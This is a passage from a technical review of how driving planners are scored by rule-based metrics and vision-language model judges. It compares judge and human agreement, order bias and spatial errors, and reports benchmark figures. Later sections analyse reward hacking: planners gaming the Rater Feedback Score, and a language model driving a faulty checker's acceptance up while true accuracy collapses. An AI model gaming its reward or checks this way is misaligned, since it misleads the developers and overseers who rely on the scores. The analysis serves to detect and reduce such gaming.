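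A judge's scores also correlate more strongly with an average rating than with one person's ratings, because averaging removes some of each rater's noise. If the scores of any two raters had a correlation of 0.6, the judge's 0.80 would correspond to about 0.69 with a single rater. The judge's scores would still correlate slightly more strongly with a typical rater's scores than the raters' scores did with one another.

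Some benchmarks use no raters. *PhyCritic* (2026) includes driving questions among its 225 pairs, but each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect answer, so the label reflects correctness rather than preference. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small VLM on 5,000 samples from NAVSIM. Rules supplied most of the labels, and another VLM, Qwen3.5, decided whether a trajectory ran a red light or crossed a solid line. After training on labels from the same source, the small model agreed with Qwen3.5 on 97.6% of those decisions. It therefore reproduces Qwen3.5's decisions well, but those decisions may or may not match people's.

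Three people could fill this gap by each labelling 200 of the DriveCritic test pairs without being told which trajectory the human drove. At ten seconds a pair, this would take each person a little over half an hour. The labels would provide a human ceiling for the 76.0% and be enough for the alternative annotator test. If half of the pairs came from the 304 that Sun and colleagues removed, the labels would also show whether people really are divided about those pairs or mostly agree that the car should have held back.

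## Where model judges and human raters disagree

DriveCritic and its annotator chose different trajectories in 280 of 1,166 test pairs. How a developer should respond depends on the cause. If the judge got distances wrong, code can measure them instead. If it rates faster driving more highly than people do, better measurements and more scenes won't help.

### Fixed rules and the drivers who break them

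Rule-based scores differ from human judgments because their formulas have no input for most of what a driver can see. When Song and colleagues scored NAVSIM's human drivers without the exception, the drivers lost points on other sub-scores as well as lane keeping and progress. The last column below shows how many points they lost on each sub-score, using the official weights.

| Sub-score of the human drivers | Training scenes | Test scenes | EPDMS lost, test scenes |
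|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, drivable area, driving direction, time to collision | 1.00 each | 1.00 each | 0 |
| Progress | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.039 |
| Traffic lights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.030 |
| Lane keeping | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| Extended comfort | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.012 |
| History comfort | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| EPDMS | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Lane keeping is scored pass or fail, so a score of 0.87 means that 13% of the drives failed. But slow progress lowered the drivers' scores more than twice as much, because progress has a larger weight. The traffic-light result is odd, because trained drivers presumably didn't run red lights in 3% of scenes. Some of these failures may be errors in the recorded data, which Cao and colleagues give as one reason for the exception.

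Lane keeping allows a car to be more than 0.5 metres off-centre for up to 2 seconds, and its progress score is

$$\text{EP}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{d_{\text{ego}}}{d_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{ego}}$ is the distance the car covers and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance a rule-based reference planner could cover. If $d_{\text{ref}}$ is under 5 metres, EPDMS discards the ratio.

Suppose a car travelling at 5 metres per second comes up behind one that has stopped partly in the lane. To get past, it has to be more than 0.5 metres off-centre between 6 and 20 metres ahead, though it can stay on its own side of the road. The reference planner would cover 28 metres in four seconds. If all three candidates get full marks on everything else, they score as follows:

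| Candidate | Distance | Progress | Time off-centre | Lane keeping | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stop behind the car | 10 m | 0.36 | 0 s | 1 | 0.80 |
| Pass at a steady 5 m/s | 20 m | 0.71 | 2.8 s | 0 | 0.79 |
| Take the same path, accelerating to 11 m/s | 32 m | 1.00 | 1.8 s | 1 | 1.00 |

EPDMS sets its lane-keeping limit as a length of time, so a driver can meet it by going faster. The third candidate gets a perfect score for speeding up beside a stopped car whose door might open. Many raters would prefer the second candidate, which EPDMS ranks last.

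The exception for human drivers fixes part of this. If the recorded driver made the steady pass, EPDMS waives lane keeping and the second candidate rises to 0.91, above the score for waiting. It still scores below the third, because the exception doesn't apply when the human's progress score is above 0. Slow driving lowered the human drivers' scores the most, and the exception rarely excuses it. Published scores also differ in how they apply the exception. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses an asterisk to mark EPDMS results that predate a correction to the exception, because the two versions can score the same pass differently.

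Low rule scores are often false alarms. Sun and colleagues collected low-scoring clips, and annotators called the driving reasonable in 84.7% of them, though some clips may not include the moment that caused the low score. In one reasonable clip, the car crosses a double yellow line because a truck has stopped in front of it. In an unreasonable one, the car stays in the oncoming lane too long. The two cases differ partly in how long the car stays across the line, and the acceptable time depends on the obstacle.

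### Distance and position

VLMs can recognise a stopped truck, but they are worse at judging how much room there is beside it. To separate these abilities, Sun and colleagues compared a VLM that scores a clip directly with one that only selects the rules and leaves code to compute them. The table also includes EPDMS and a simpler image classifier. All figures are for the same 1,083 clips, and guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

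| Method | Trained on labelled clips | AUC | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM scores the clip | No | 50.1% | 46% to 54% |
| VLM selects rules, code computes them | No | 56.1% | 52% to 60% |
| EPDMS | No | 57.7% | 54% to 62% |
| Image classifier judges the clip | Yes | 58.4% | 54% to 62% |
| Image classifier selects rules, code computes them | Yes | 55.1% | 51% to 59% |
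| VLM scores the clip | Yes | 68.7% | 65% to 72% |
| VLM selects rules, code computes them | Yes | 78.0% | 75% to 81% |

Computing the rules in code helps the VLM both before and after training. But before training, the VLM's selection of rules did no better than EPDMS, which applies its rules everywhere, so the gain from 50.1% to 56.1% at that stage may come entirely from the rules. Only the trained VLM seems able to identify when a rule should not apply.

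The later gain of 9.3 points is much larger than the noise, but spatial error may not be the only cause. The VLM that selected rules learned from seven labels per clip, while the VLM that scored directly learned from a single verdict and never received the computed rule results. Giving the direct scorer those results as text would show whether it lacked measurements or a good way of combining them.

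*Evaluating Vision-Language Models as Evaluators in Path Planning* (Aghzal, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested nine VLMs outside driving. The models compared two routes through a maze for a stated purpose, such as steering a large truck that can't make sharp turns. Measurements of the routes determined the right answer, so there were no human raters. On 1,050 pairs, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o was right 66.5% of the time with flat images alone, 86.0% with the images and the measurements as text, and 89.4% with the text alone. Adding the text to the images raised Qwen2-VL-7B from 50.2% to 73.1%.

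GPT-4o identified the route with fewer sharp turns 76% of the time, but it identified the route that came closest to a wall only 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. Even with a single obstacle and large differences in distance, it identified the nearer of two points only 77% of the time and the nearer of two curves 59% of the time. This is worrying for driving, where a judge has to detect when one path passes half a metre closer to a cyclist than another.

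Training on more examples didn't fix the problem. After training on 13,500 pairs of images, LLaVA-NeXT-7B was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% when it trained with the measurements. Aghzal and colleagues traced the weakness to the model's image encoder. Training several image encoders to tell routes apart raised their accuracy on that narrower task from about 50% to 72–78%, but this tested only the encoders, not a complete judge.

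These models date from 2024, and current ones surely have better vision. But the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did little or no better than guessing on Sun and colleagues' clips, although they may also have applied a different standard of reasonable driving.

Sun and colleagues give one example of DriveCritic making this kind of mistake. A vehicle blocks the lane ahead, but DriveCritic's explanation describes the lane as unblocked and both trajectories as keeping to their lane. DriveCritic then chooses the trajectory the annotator rejected, while DriveJudge chooses the other one. The lane-keeping error is surprising because DriveCritic receives both trajectories' lane-keeping scores as text. If those scores were correct, DriveCritic either didn't use them or produced an explanation that didn't match them, so better measurements might not have helped. A single example from the developers of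 a competing judge can't show how common such errors are.

### Answers without images

A model judge can also agree with people while making little use of the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) asked VLMs whether a particular road user was going ahead, turning left or turning right, then repeated the questions with a black image. The accuracies come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests there were about 200 questions.

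| Who answered | With the image | With a black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 always answered "going ahead", so its 50.0% accuracy is the baseline for giving that answer every time. GPT-4o scored about nine points higher, with or without an image. Xie and colleagues think it guessed from the question, which specified the camera and the road user's position in the image. The two models whose accuracy collapsed without the image had been using it.

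People and VLMs also reacted differently to damaged images, such as ones with simulated fog or a failing camera. On questions about what the car itself would do, people's average score fell from 69.5 to 54.1 out of 100, while GPT-4o's fell from 45.4 to 44.3. Agreement between people and a model in clear daylight may therefore not hold in bad weather.

Driving judges also receive clues in text, such as the progress and lane-keeping scores in DriveCritic's prompt. Running DriveCritic on the same pairs with black images would show how much it relies on these scores, but Song and colleagues don't report such a test. The closest test of DriveJudge removed the overhead map but kept the camera images, which lowered the untrained version's AUC from 56.1% to 52.4%. With 1,083 clips, that difference could be noise.

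### The order of the two trajectories

A person asked to compare trajectories A and B should prefer the same one if someone swaps the labels. Song and colleagues swapped the two trajectories in every test pair and asked each model again.

The results also reveal how accurate a judge is when its verdict is stable. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be its agreement with the annotator in the two orders, $s$ the share of pairs on which it chose the same trajectory both times, and $q$ its agreement on those stable pairs. On each of the other pairs it chose one trajectory and then the other, so it was right exactly once. Adding up the correct answers gives

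$$a_1+a_2=2sq+(1-s),\qquad q=\frac{a_1+a_2-(1-s)}{2s}$$

For DriveCritic, this is (0.760 + 0.765 − 0.182) / 1.636, or 82%.

| Model | Agreement, original order | Agreement, swapped | Same trajectory both times | Agreement on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 64.8% | 61.3% | 55.8% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 48.0% | 48.7% | 74.9% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after imitation | 64.5% | 64.9% | 78.0% | 69% |
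| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.5% | 81.8% | 82% |

Stable verdicts alone are weak evidence of accuracy. The untrained Qwen model kept the same verdict on three quarters of the pairs and was right on fewer than half of them. A changed verdict from DriveCritic is still a useful warning, because on the roughly 212 pairs where its verdict changed, its two answers together contain no information about which trajectory the annotator preferred.

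If the judge were shown each pair in both orders and its answer picked at random when the two differed, its agreement with the annotator would stay at about 76%. Sending those 212 pairs to the annotator instead would raise the total to 85%, but the annotator would have to label 18% of the pairs. This improvement is calculated from the reported figures, and Song and colleagues didn't test it.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with order. DriveCritic's answers are slightly random, so some might have changed even if the same questions had been repeated in the original order. Such a repeat would have provided a control.

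GPT-4o did much worse on the maze routes. It chose the second route in 772 of 1,050 pairs, and in 792 after Aghzal and colleagues swapped the order of the routes. A model that kept choosing the same routes would have chosen the second one only 278 times after the swap. So in at least 514 pairs, or 49%, GPT-4o chose the second route both before and after the swap. Replacing the names "Path 1" and "Path 2" with random codes barely changed this tendency.

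The order in which a judge sees two trajectories can decide a comparison between planners. If a developer always listed planner A first, and the judge picked the first trajectory in all of the 18% of pairs where order matters, A would appear to win 59% of scenes against an equally good rival. Shuffling the order turns this bias into random error. Scoring each trajectory separately avoids the problem.

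Song and colleagues also tried presenting the trajectories as coordinates in text, as paths drawn onto the camera image, and as separate overhead maps. They found the maps the most reliable, but published no figures for the other formats.

### Instructions

GPT-5's agreement rose from 55.2% to 82% once it had instructions distilled from the annotator's guideline. How much of this large increase came from the instructions depends on which pairs each figure covers.

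The 55.2% covers all 1,166 pairs. The 82% that Song and colleagues report for GPT-5 "on the verified test set" most likely covers only the 503 progress-only test pairs, though the phrase could also mean all 1,166. The instructions came from the guideline for progress-only pairs, and they cite the figure to justify using GPT-5 to label pairs of that type.

Always choosing the human-driven trajectory would match 60.4% of the labels on those pairs, so 82% is a good result. The same rule would match 78.2% on all 1,166 pairs, where 82% would be only slightly better. A score of 82% on all the pairs would also mean that GPT-5 beat DriveCritic without any training, which Song and colleagues would surely have mentioned.

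If the 82% does refer to the progress-only pairs, the size of the guideline's effect is unknown, because nobody has published GPT-5's result on those pairs with the general prompt. That result could already have been 82% if GPT-5 matched only 35% of the labels on the lane-against-progress pairs. A rate that low is plausible for a model that penalizes leaving the lane, since EPDMS matched only about 43% of those labels. The guideline probably did help, but measuring how much would require running both prompts on the same 503 pairs.

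Xie and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the wording of the question. When they mentioned what was wrong with a damaged image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points for dark images and 9 for foggy ones. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average, and the model began to answer that it couldn't tell what the road user was doing. That is arguably a better answer than a guess, but the model gave it only when told about the damage. Xie and colleagues also found that a model grading written answers gave different scores when they changed its grading instructions.

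Prompt instructions can also prevent disagreement between the judge and human raters. DriveJudge's prompt includes instructions that collision rules are critical whenever other road users or obstacles are visible, and that lane-keeping rules can be too strict around roadworks. These instructions are sensible, but they mean that part of the judge's apparent understanding of context comes from whoever wrote the prompt.

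### Motion and comfort

A single image may look the same whether a car in the oncoming lane is parked or approaching. In the scene with the delivery truck, suppose such a car is 60 metres ahead. If it is parked, a car passing the truck at 5 metres per second still has 40 metres of clear road after four seconds. If it is approaching at 10 metres per second, the two cars meet after four seconds.

DriveCritic receives one frame and DriveJudge four, but neither team tested the same judge with both inputs, so the size of this effect is unknown. Xie and colleagues removed questions that depended on movement over time or on small cues such as a turn signal after GPT-4o got them wrong, so their accuracy figures leave out some of the cases where motion matters most.

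More recorded frames would help a judge predict what other road users will do, but they wouldn't show the car following the candidate path. *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) includes a method that simulates each candidate path and gives the VLM a row of screenshots of the robot moving along it. A driving version would need rendered camera views for every candidate.

Comfort is even harder to see. DriveCritic's overhead maps show each trajectory as eight points half a second apart. If a judge could read each position to within about 10 centimetres, its estimate of acceleration would be off by about 1 metre per second squared:

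$$a_t\approx\frac{p_{t+1}-2p_t+p_{t-1}}{0.5^2},\qquad \text{error}\approx\frac{\sqrt6\times0.1}{0.25}\approx1.0$$

That is good enough to spot an emergency stop. For jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, the error would be about 3.6 metres per second cubed, too large to tell a smooth start from a rough one.

A judge shown only one plan lacks some of the information EPDMS uses to score comfort. History comfort depends on the car's past movement (*CodeWAM*, 2026), and extended comfort depends on the planner's other plans (*DriveVLA-M0*, 2026).

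There is no good evidence on how often VLM judges and people disagree about comfort. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their analysis because it is subjective and hard to assess by eye, and both trajectories in each of their pairs have perfect comfort scores. Sun and colleagues include comfort as one of DriveJudge's rules but don't report accuracy on it separately. Code can compute acceleration and jerk exactly, but neither code nor raters looking at plotted paths can judge well whether a passenger would mind them.

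### Cautious and fast driving

EPDMS gives weight to progress, so it favours faster driving. A planner that covers 10% less distance than an otherwise equal one can score up to 0.031 lower. The eight planner versions that Sun and colleagues scored were only 0.047 apart from best to worst. Yet DriveCritic's annotator preferred the slower trajectory in 60.4% of pairs that differed only in progress.

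RFS has no such preference built into its formula, which penalises a planner equally for being 5 metres behind a rated trajectory or 5 metres ahead of it. Xu and colleagues show one planner that lost points for going around a cyclist too slowly and another that lost points for turning left slightly too fast in snow. The raters' preferences still affect the score, and Dandekar and colleagues' experiment suggests that those preferences depend partly on how well people think the car drives.

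No published study seems to measure whether VLM judges prefer faster or slower driving than raters do. DriveCritic's totals on the full and filtered test sets imply that it was wrong on about 25% of the progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower trajectory. Its error rate on pairs in which the annotator preferred the faster one is unknown. If that rate were 10%, a faster planner that annotators preferred half the time would appear to win 57.5% of progress-only comparisons. DriveJudge can rarely choose the slower trajectory.

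The maze study is weak evidence that such preferences exist. In one scenario, a firefighting robot had to search as much of a building as possible, so a longer route was better, but GPT-4o still tended to favour the shorter one. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that this preference came from training, where the shortest path is usually the right answer. A driving judge could likewise have learned to favour progress.

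### Errors that don't average out

Some of these errors should cancel over many scenes. If a judge misreads the distance to a kerb by half a metre in either direction, equally often for every planner, the planners' ranking does not change. Order effects do not change it either, once the developer shuffles the trajectories.

A judge that can't detect a fault favours the planners that have it. If it can't distinguish a gap of 30 centimetres from one of a metre, it gives the same verdict to a planner that passes cyclists at either distance. If it can't detect jerk, it rates rough braking the same as smooth braking. Such a judge may look unbiased when two planners drive alike, then fail when one of them is worse in the respect it can't detect.

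The missing context in EPDMS seems to affect current planners about equally, since switching to DriveJudge raised the scores of all eight planners in Sun and colleagues' study by similar amounts. But DriveJudge uses most of the same rules, so this comparison can't reveal biases that the two scores share, such as a bias toward progress.

### When the rater may be wrong

Human labels also contain errors. In Xie and colleagues' test, people misjudged what another road user was doing in 6.7% of questions, even with clear images. Unclear graphics may explain some of the votes for collisions in the surveys by Helou and colleagues and by Pohl and colleagues. In such cases, a judge with access to exact object positions could be right and still score lower for disagreeing with the human labels. The same could happen to a judge that lacked the hindsight of Waymo's raters.

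DriveCritic's order test suggests which human labels to check for errors. In about 171 pairs, the judge chose the same trajectory in both presentation orders and the annotator chose the other. Each of these is either a consistent mistake by the judge or a pair where a second person might agree with the judge. If 5% of the annotator's 1,166 labels were wrong, that would be about 58, so most of the 171 disagreements would still be the judge's errors.

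When annotators and rules disagree, it is harder to tell which is wrong. Sun and colleagues' computed scores matched the annotators' labels on at most 93.8% of clips, even when they used those labels to decide which rules to drop. Most of the remaining 6.2% are probably clips that the annotators called unreasonable but that scored too high on the rules to be classed that way. Only 15.3% of all clips were labeled unreasonable, so the mismatches could make up as much as 40% of the unreasonable clips. The annotators may have been too strict about some of these. In others they saw something that DriveJudge's seven rules don't measure, such as a car running a red light.

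## What happens when planners are trained on the proxy

Training a planner on a proxy's scores pushes it towards trajectories that the proxy overrates, and an audit done before training can miss those trajectories. Raising the score this way without improving the driving is called reward hacking. It is called overoptimisation when further gains in the score make the driving worse.

### Optimising an imperfect score

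Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of trajectory $y$ in scene $x$, which nobody can observe directly, and let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the proxy's estimate of it. In the formulation that Liu and colleagues give for language models, training looks for the planner

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the last term is the penalty for moving away from the starting planner $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the proxy's error is $e=\hat r-u$, the true quality of the trained planner is

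$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[u]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]$$

An audit measures $e$ on trajectories from the old planner, but this equation uses $e$ on trajectories from the new one. Training favours trajectories with a high $\hat r$, and some of those have a high $\hat r$ only because $e$ is high.

Suppose a planner passes the delivery truck safely 99% of the time, and the proxy gives those trajectories a 7. The other 1% clip the truck, but the proxy can't detect the contact and gives them a 10 for their progress. An audit of 200 trajectories would contain about two that clip the truck.

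| How the developer uses the proxy | Share of resulting trajectories that hit the truck |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% |
| Picks the highest-scoring of 12 | 11% |
| Picks the highest-scoring of 128 | 72% |
| Trains on it with $\beta=1$ | 17% |
| Trains on it with $\beta=0.5$ | 80% |

The last two rows use the exact solution from the derivation of DPO, which multiplies each trajectory's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales.

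The example is deliberately unfavourable. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality and both are normally distributed, optimising the score does improve the driving, but the real gain is $\rho^2$ times the apparent one, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $\hat r$ and $u$. With a correlation of 0.7, about half of the apparent improvement is real.

Researchers first ran into the problem with language models. Liu and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Gao and colleagues (2023), among others, on picking the best of several answers by predicted reward. They also cite Pan and colleagues (2022) on outputs that reward models score highly but people dislike, such as repetitive or overlong text. Common precautions include averaging the scores of several reward models and lowering the score where the estimate is uncertain.

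The decline can be fast. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), where each run sampled only 320 answers, reinforcement learning against a faulty automatic checker raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. However, more than half of the model's answers already exploited the checker before this training began, so the training had many such answers to reinforce.

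### Poutine and AutoVLA

Two entries in Waymo's 2025 challenge seem to show that the choice of reward matters. Poutine, which trained on RFS, scored 7.986, and AutoVLA, which trained on ADE, scored 7.556. Both used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several trajectories per scene and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Xu, Lin and colleagues say that Poutine gained much more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA did, mainly because of the reward, and conclude that reinforcement learning works particularly well when the reward matches the evaluation metric.

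The scores before and after this stage don't support that explanation:

| | Poutine | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | RFS | ADE, with a penalty for long reasoning |
| Driving data | WOD-E2E and CoVLA (Japan) | WOD-E2E, nuPlan and nuScenes |
| Test RFS before reinforcement learning | 7.91 | 7.45 |
| Test RFS after | 7.99 | 7.56 |
| Five-second ADE after | 2.74 m | 2.96 m |
| RFS on the Spotlight scenes after | 6.89 | 6.94 |

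Before reinforcement learning, Poutine scored 0.46 points higher than AutoVLA. The training added 0.08 points to Poutine's score, with RFS as the reward, and 0.11 to AutoVLA's, with ADE as the reward. Neither gain is much larger than the uncertainty in an average over 1,505 scenes, so these results don't show that either reward is better.

Poutine also has a better ADE than AutoVLA, although only AutoVLA trained on ADE. The two measures are not quite the same, because the leaderboard measures ADE from the top-rated trajectory and AutoVLA's reward measured it from the recorded drive. HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning, scored 7.736, ahead of AutoVLA. The planners also differed in their prompts and in the written reasoning they learned from. Rowe and colleagues found that leaving out either the Japanese data or the written reasoning lowered the score of Poutine's base model by about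 0.17 points on the validation scenes, roughly twice what training on RFS added on the test set.

A fair comparison would train the same planner once with each reward. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did half of this in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, where they retrained AutoVLA with RFS as the reward. Its score on 100 held-out scenes rose only from 6.74 to 6.79. They had first retrained it on Waymo's data alone, so the result isn't directly comparable with AutoVLA's challenge entry. Still, it doesn't suggest that the wrong reward was holding AutoVLA back.

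### Two ways to game the Rater Feedback Score

Lu and colleagues, of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, Tsinghua University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, retrained AutoVLA to compare it with their own method, DIAL. DIAL also trains a planner on RFS, but it modifies the score because the team identified two ways a planner could game the original.

The first way to exploit the score is to drift off the rated trajectory between the checkpoints at 3 and 5 seconds. Suppose the top-rated trajectory, which scores 10, passes the delivery truck with a gap of 75 centimetres. A plan that matches it at 3 and 5 seconds but is 2 metres further to the right at 4 seconds, when the car is beside the truck, would hit the truck and still score 10.

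A planner can also fit whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match. If braking in a straight line is rated 8 and passing is rated 9, a planner can score 8 in many scenes without learning to pass. It is debatable whether this is a loophole, since the three rated trajectories are meant to allow several good answers. Lu and colleagues are concerned that the planner learns which trajectory shapes score well in the training scenes but not when to use them.

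Their modified reward checks the plan at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. It also replaces the maximum at each checkpoint $a$ with a weighted average:

$$\tilde R_a=\sum_{p}\frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\;y_p\,d_{p,a}$$

Here $y_p$ is the rater's score for trajectory $p$, and $d_{p,a}$ is 1 inside that trajectory's trust region and shrinks towards 0 outside it. The setting $\tau$ determines how strongly the average favours the highest-rated trajectory. The main version of DIAL uses $\tau = 0.3$.

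The extra checkpoints only partly close the first loophole. If the sideways threshold at 4 seconds is midway between those at 3 and 5 seconds, it is about 1.2 metres at this speed. If we consider only the rated pass and ignore the weighting, the plan that swerves 2 metres into the truck scores 2 at that checkpoint and 10 at the other four, for an average of 8.4. A plan that swerves only 1 metre still hits the truck but loses no points.

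The weighted average also introduces a new problem, because the modified reward can be higher for a plan the raters liked less. Suppose the raters gave passing a 9 and gave two slightly different ways of waiting behind the truck an 8 each. With $\tau=0.3$, the weights are 0.40 for passing and 0.30 for each way of waiting. At a checkpoint where the car has clearly either passed or waited, a plan that matches the pass scores 0.40 × 9, or 3.6. A plan that waits inside both of the other trust regions scores 2 × 0.30 × 8, or 4.8. A planner can't change the weights, as Lu and colleagues point out, but it can still gain by staying where trust regions overlap.

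### Training with eight intents

A planner that learns from one recorded drive per scene tends to produce near-copies of the same manoeuvre, and GRPO then has little to compare. It gives trajectory $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)+\epsilon}$$

where $R$ is the set of rewards for that scene. If sixteen trajectories all pass the truck in the same way and score 8, every weight is 0 and the planner learns nothing. If their scores differ by a few hundredths, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences, and the planner learns from noise.

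DIAL therefore has the planner try different manoeuvres. Simple rules label each recorded trajectory with one of eight intents: cruise, accelerate, decelerate, turn left or right, change lane left or right, or make a U-turn. The planner learns to predict trajectories both with and without a given intent, and combining the two predictions strengthens the effect of the intent. During reinforcement learning, the planner produces two trajectories for each intent, or sixteen per scene. When the planner is in use, a small classifier picks one intent from the images and the car's state.

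### Results on training and held-out scenes

Lu and colleagues trained on 338 of 438 rated scenes and held out the other 100. According to the abstract, DIAL raised the standard RFS on the held-out scenes from 7.681 to 8.211, although the tables give the starting score as 7.696. On all 438 scenes, the score reached 8.631.

The full set includes the training scenes, so 8.631 says little about new ones. But together with the held-out scores it allows an estimate of how much each planner improved on the scenes it trained on, assuming that all scores are plain averages:

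| Planner | Held-out RFS, before and after | Gain, held-out scenes | Gain, training scenes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAM-Flow | 5.55 → 5.63 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Curious-VLA | 5.81 → 5.95 | 0.15 | 1.68 |
| AutoVLA | 6.74 → 6.79 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| ReCogDrive | 7.40 → 7.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| DIAL | 7.70 → 8.21 | 0.52 | 1.48 |

DIAL gained the most on held-out scenes, but it gained almost three times as much on the training scenes. Curious-VLA gained about eleven times as much on the training scenes as on the held-out ones. Much of what these two planners learned seems specific to the training scenes, which isn't surprising given that there were only 338.

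The 8.211 score is also somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues selected the best checkpoint from the training run using the same 100 scenes on which they report the score. They appear to have chosen $\tau$ and the number of samples per intent on those scenes as well. Waymo's hidden test set would give a less biased score.

To find out whether the variety of intents mattered, they repeated the training with sixteen samples from a single intent per scene:

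| Intent used in training | Best held-out RFS |
|---|---|
| All eight (DIAL) | 8.211 |
| One at random | 7.992 |
| The classifier's prediction | 7.864 |
| That of the recorded drive | 7.783 |
| That of the top-rated trajectory | 7.728 |

All four single-intent planners declined after their peaks. At the point in training where DIAL peaked, they trailed it by 0.67 to 1.98 points, with scores between about 6.2 and 7.5. All four were by then worse than the planner had been before this training, when it scored 7.70. DIAL's score also fell after its peak, but only modestly. A developer without held-out ratings would not have known when to stop training.

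Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. After training, they compared the best of sixteen trajectories with a single one and found the gap was largest for DIAL. They say the order of these gaps exactly matches the order of held-out scores, but the last two planners in the table swap places when ranked by peak score.

With the classifier's intent, the score on the training scenes kept rising while the held-out score fell. This is a sign of memorising, which is a more precise reading than Lu and colleagues' description of it as the signature of reward hacking. Held-out RFS exposes a planner that has memorised the ratings, because it does badly on new scenes. But a planner that has learned to exploit the formula, for example by cutting close to obstacles inside the trust regions, would keep its high score on new scenes, because the formula has the same weaknesses there. Only a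 measure other than RFS can detect that kind of hacking.

### What the reward changes achieved

The same limitation affects the test of the modified reward. Lu and colleagues trained seven versions of the planner with different rewards and scored each with standard RFS on the held-out scenes:

| How the reward combines the rated trajectories | Checkpoints | Best held-out RFS |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (the original) | 3 and 5 s | 7.990 |
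| Maximum | 1 to 5 s | 7.965 |
| Weighted average, $\tau=1.0$ | 3 and 5 s | 8.147 |
| Weighted average, $\tau=1.0$ | 1 to 5 s | 8.130 |
| Weighted average, $\tau=0.5$ | 1 to 5 s | 8.097 |
| Weighted average, $\tau=0.3$ | 1 to 5 s | 8.211 |
| Plain average | 1 to 5 s | 7.834 |

Adding checkpoints at 1, 2 and 4 seconds barely changed the standard RFS score. Standard RFS ignores positions at those times, so this result would be expected whether or not the extra checkpoints improved the plans there. A better test would have been to count how often plans strayed between the standard checkpoints, with and without the extra ones. That count would also show whether planners exploit the gaps between checkpoints at all, which the RFS scores don't.

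The weighted average seems to add about 0.16. But the scores go down and then up as $\tau$ falls from 1.0 to 0.3, which suggests that differences of 0.1 may be noise. DIAL reached 7.990 with the original reward, so more than half of its gain didn't depend on the changes to the reward. The number of samples per intent mattered about as much as those changes. One sample gave 7.962, two gave 8.211, three gave 8.094 and four gave 8.033.

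Lu and colleagues acknowledge that eight hand-coded intents may not cover rare manoeuvres and that a few hundred rated scenes may not represent the hardest situations.

### Beating the recorded drive

DIAL's 8.211 is higher than the recorded drives' 8.13, but the comparison doesn't establish much. The 8.13 matches the average that Rowe and colleagues found over all 479 validation scenes, while the 8.211 is an average over 100. Those 100 seem to be easier for this planner, because before reinforcement learning it scored about 0.4 points higher on them than on the 338 training scenes. If scene scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 100 scenes has a standard error of 0.2, more than twice the 0.08-point difference between DIAL and the recorded drives.

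Even if the planner reliably outscored the recorded driver, that wouldn't mean it drives better. The planner was trained to produce trajectories close to ones that a rater liked. The recorded driver was only trying to get past the obstacle, and can lose points for a reasonable choice that nobody rated.

Before any reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues reached an RFS of 9.14 by generating 128 trajectories per scene, sixteen for each intent, and keeping the one with the highest RFS. Four other planners stayed below 8.13 with the same number of attempts. This is decent evidence that intents produce more varied trajectories, which the test was meant to check.

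Choosing the best of the 128 trajectories requires the raters' scores for the scene, which a car on the road doesn't have, so the score of 9.14 isn't evidence of driving at that level. Lu and colleagues say this too. If each trajectory had only a 2% chance of matching the top-rated one, and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 128 would match it in 92% of scenes, while the recorded driver had only one attempt. Lu and colleagues also compare the 9.14 with a score of 8.5 for the planner RAP, which they describe as the best of 64 "over a learned rater". If a trained model made RAP's selection without the human ratings, that was a much harder task.

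To use the 128 trajectories on the road, a developer would need a model judge to choose among them, and the judge would have 128 chances per scene to overrate one. DriveTTO's results suggest that this is a problem, because a single scorer made worse selections when the pool was larger. RFS can also overrate a plan when used as a selector, because it can give a plan that hits the truck the same score as one that stops in time.

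### Fresh human ratings

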